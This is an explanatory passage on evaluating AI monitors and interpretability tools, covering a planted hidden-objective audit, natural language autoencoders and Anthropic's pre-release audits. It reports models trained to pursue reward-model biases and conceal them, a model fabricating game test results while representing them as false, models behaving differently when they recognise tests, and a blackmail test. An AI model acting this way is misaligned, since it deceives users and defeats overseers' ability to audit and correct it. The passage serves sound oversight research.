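The baseline comparison should include what it takes to set up each tool. In a comment on *EIS XIII*, Casper, who had called for such comparisons, conceded that sparse autoencoders are hard to compare fairly with other ways of editing a model because they take so much computing power to set up. Tools should also be tested on unfamiliar examples, because familiar ones can hide their weaknesses, as they did for some sparse autoencoder probes in the harmful-intent test. The linear probe held up so well on new jailbreaks that Smith and colleagues expect developers could already use such probes for cheap monitoring of leading models.

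### Two monitors and a million conversations

Suppose the company has tested two monitors and has to choose one. In a million conversations, 100 are harmful. Monitor A catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Monitor B catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 90 | 80 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 20 |
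| False alarms | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Alerts for each harmful conversation caught | 112 | 13.5 |

Tool A flags more harmful conversations than tool B, but the company's reviewers have to read its alerts to find them. If they can read 1,000 alerts and pick them at random, they will find about nine harmful conversations with tool A and 74 with tool B. They will find more with tool A only if they can read more than about 8,970 alerts. If tool A also ranked its alerts by how suspicious they were, reviewers could start at the top and might not need to read as many to find more than they would with tool B.

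If a company can read every alert, the choice depends on how harmful a miss would be. Tool A finds ten more harmful conversations but requires about 9,000 more reviews, or about 900 for each extra conversation it finds. If a review costs £5, tool A is worth using when catching one more harmful conversation is worth over £4,500. That is probably too much to spend on catching one more rude message, but not on stopping someone from getting help with a biological weapon.

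A single accuracy figure is not enough to choose a tool. Tool A classifies 99.0% of all conversations correctly and tool B 99.9%, but a tool that never raises an alarm would get 99.99%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on harmful and harmless conversations, reverses this order. It is 94.5% for tool A, 90.0% for tool B and 50% for the tool that never raises an alarm. Neither measure includes the number of reviewers or the harm from a miss. Download counts are even less useful because they contain no information about errors.

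Proxy metrics can still save time once someone has shown that they predict what matters. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend treating qualities such as stability or sparsity as hypotheses, and checking for each task whether explanations that score well on them help people perform better.

### Searching for a planted objective

In a 2025 auditing experiment, Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a language model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and had teams look for it. The objective was to score well with the reward model, the program that rates a chatbot's answers during training.

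The researchers planted the objective in two stages. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from a harmless preference for recipes with chocolate to a harmful bias against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

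Access to the training data was crucial to success in early work on this task. In a follow-up study with AI agents as auditors, a sparse autoencoder let agents find the objective only if the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Plain search by meaning also did well in the 2025 experiment. Marks took this mainly as evidence that interpretability tools are less necessary than he had thought, rather than as a fault in sparse autoencoders.

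Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the audit with AI agents and a new tool. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One turns a set of activations into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The researchers trained both the NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text without the invented documents, then varied what the agents could search:

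| Training data the agent could search | Sparse autoencoder | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable help | Agents could find the objective |
| First stage only, including the invented documents | No reliable help | No benefit, because search alone did well |
| Everything | No reliable help | Agents succeeded more often |

The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none that revealed the objective behind them. Agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than those that could search everything. Agents with all the data seemed to assume the fault came from later training, so they mostly searched there and missed the invented documents.

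Some choices in this test favoured the NLA. The researchers applied it to a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never the objective, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model. This was reasonable because such evidence can reveal the objective, but it helped tools like the NLA. The test also covered only one planted objective, even though the agents ran many times.

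The results can still guide a choice. A developer that holds the training data should search it first, because this takes little effort and worked well here. An outside auditor without the data has good reason to try an NLA.

### What Anthropic used before release in 2026

Anthropic also uses NLAs to examine models before release, as its system cards show. A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran. In February 2026, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported experiments with three kinds of tool: sparse autoencoder features; attribution graphs, which trace how learned features affect one another; and activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations. By September, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's main tool for examining internal states was an NLA.

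For that card, an AI investigator built on Claude read transcripts and NLA explanations, looking for differences between what the model wrote and what its activations seemed to represent. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that one version won decisively in its test runs. The NLA explanations described these results as invented. A careful reader could have caught the false claim without an NLA, because the model had no way to run code in that session. The NLA added evidence that the model represented the results as false while presenting them as real, which would make the claim a lie rather than a mistake.

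Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found pointed to significant misalignment, but the investigator read only transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it could not find problems in conversations that looked normal. All the activations came from an early version of the model. Anthropic also gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the investigation.

Anthropic also uses internal evidence in its cards to judge evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. In its June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

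Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their NLA measure indirectly on Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 explanations indicated awareness. They then tried three comparisons that should change the result:

- Tests against real use: the measure was generally higher on tests, often when the model had written nothing about being tested.
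- Steering: turning awareness up or down in the activations moved the measure in the expected direction on all six tests they tried.
- Realism: rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real use never raised the measure, although several of the decreases were small enough to be chance.

This is good evidence that the measure responds to evaluation awareness, but its error rates are uncertain. The NLA flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing tests. With a sample that small, the true rate of flags on ordinary transcripts could be from 0.5% to 14%. The NLA also missed cases in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail. It flagged awareness less often than the model stated it in writing, apparently because the measure covered only 50 tokens of a very long response. A low reading therefore does not show that a model is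 unaware of being tested.

In November, Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that an AI judge linked internal signs of awareness to a specific choice the model made. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because the judge cannot show what the model would have done without that awareness. Anthropic could test this by steering awareness down and comparing the model's choices. It already steered Claude Opus 4.6 in this way on nine alignment tests.

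These results matter because Anthropic uses its alignment assessments in broader safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cites the assessment to support its claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is unlikely. It also lists as a limitation the possibility that models have more evaluation awareness than Anthropic believes. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic therefore based the change on what models had done rather than on results from an interpretability tool.

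### When a tool need not beat a baseline

Some researchers, including Peng and colleagues, argue that a tool can be worth using for exploration even if it performs worse than baselines on other tasks. Moshkovitz and colleagues also limit their criticism to methods presented as helping particular users, and exempt research into how deep learning works.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to find faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The NLA did not have to be reliable here, because the team could confirm its suggestion in the training data.

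This confirmation is necessary because NLA explanations often contain false details. When a text mentions a dynasty, for example, the explanation may name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for general themes and trust claims more when they recur at neighbouring tokens.

Marks thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions should be useful already. He attributes only about 35% of its expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated, and more to cases like the biographies, where people know the problem but lack examples that isolate it. For instance, a model might tell people what it believes is true or what it thinks they believe, and the two answers are the same whenever people are right. Another researcher in the discussion doubted that this problem would arise often, since a team could put its effort into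 creating better examples instead of interpretability. They disagree partly about whether people can still create such examples when they can't check a model's answers themselves.

An exploratory tool can be worth using if it produces leads that someone can check. But when the tool finds nothing, a developer who wants to cite that as evidence of safety needs to know how often it finds planted faults.

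### A checklist for the published evidence

Most people choosing a tool will rely at least partly on published papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a five-point checklist for judging papers about explanation methods. It could help the many practitioners in their survey who did not know how to check an explanation. The table applies the checklist to the NLA measure of evaluation awareness.

| Question from the checklist | NLA measure of evaluation awareness |
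|---|---|
| Is the goal precisely defined for its intended use? | Mostly. A written rubric decides which explanations count as awareness. |
| Could an experiment refute the claims? | Yes. Steering or more realistic prompts could have failed to move the measure. |
| Do suitable tests check faithfulness? | Partly. The measure moves in the right direction, but a reading of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. |
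| Is there a concrete real-world use? | Yes. Developers can compare models before release. |
| Have people tested it in that setting? | Partly. Anthropic's staff used NLAs in a real audit, but the controlled auditing test used AI agents. |

Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that there may be no single paper that meets all five criteria, though earlier papers have met each one separately. The checklist leaves out a comparison with simpler methods and error rates at the fault's real-world frequency, so a monitor could meet all five criteria and still be a worse choice than a keyword search.

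### One standard tool or several

If developers standardize on one tool, they can compare models over time. The rise from 35% to 43% in evaluation awareness, for example, means little unless Anthropic measured both models the same way. Each developer also pays for only one set of software and training.

But then everyone has the same blind spots. Running tools A and B together would miss only about two of the 100 harmful conversations if their mistakes are unrelated, but would still miss ten if B catches nothing that A misses. Either way, the reviewers might have to read up to about 11,100 alerts. A second tool is most useful if it fails on different cases, which the company can check by running both on the same planted faults. Tools from one family may fail on too many of the same cases. In Anthropic's September analysis, Claude models investigated the transcripts and grouped the findings,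 and NLAs are built from copies of the model being examined.

Using many tools makes a false finding more likely. If a developer runs 20 independent tools on a sound model and each has a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one is 64%. A developer with many results could also publish only the most reassuring ones. Developers can control both problems more easily if they decide in advance which tools to run and what would count as a finding.

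A better option is to standardize the tests rather than the tools. Developers could share a set of planted faults and unfamiliar cases, and report each tool's detection rate, false alarms and cost. They could keep one tool in place to track trends and add others that are good at finding the faults it misses. They could then accept a new tool because of its results, even if it isn't popular yet.

However, shared tests become less useful as their answers become known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it lacked information about the 2025 auditing experiment. A model trained on accounts of the experiment could identify the planted objective without investigating, and developers could tune their tools to find it. Someone would have to keep creating new faults and withhold some from publication.
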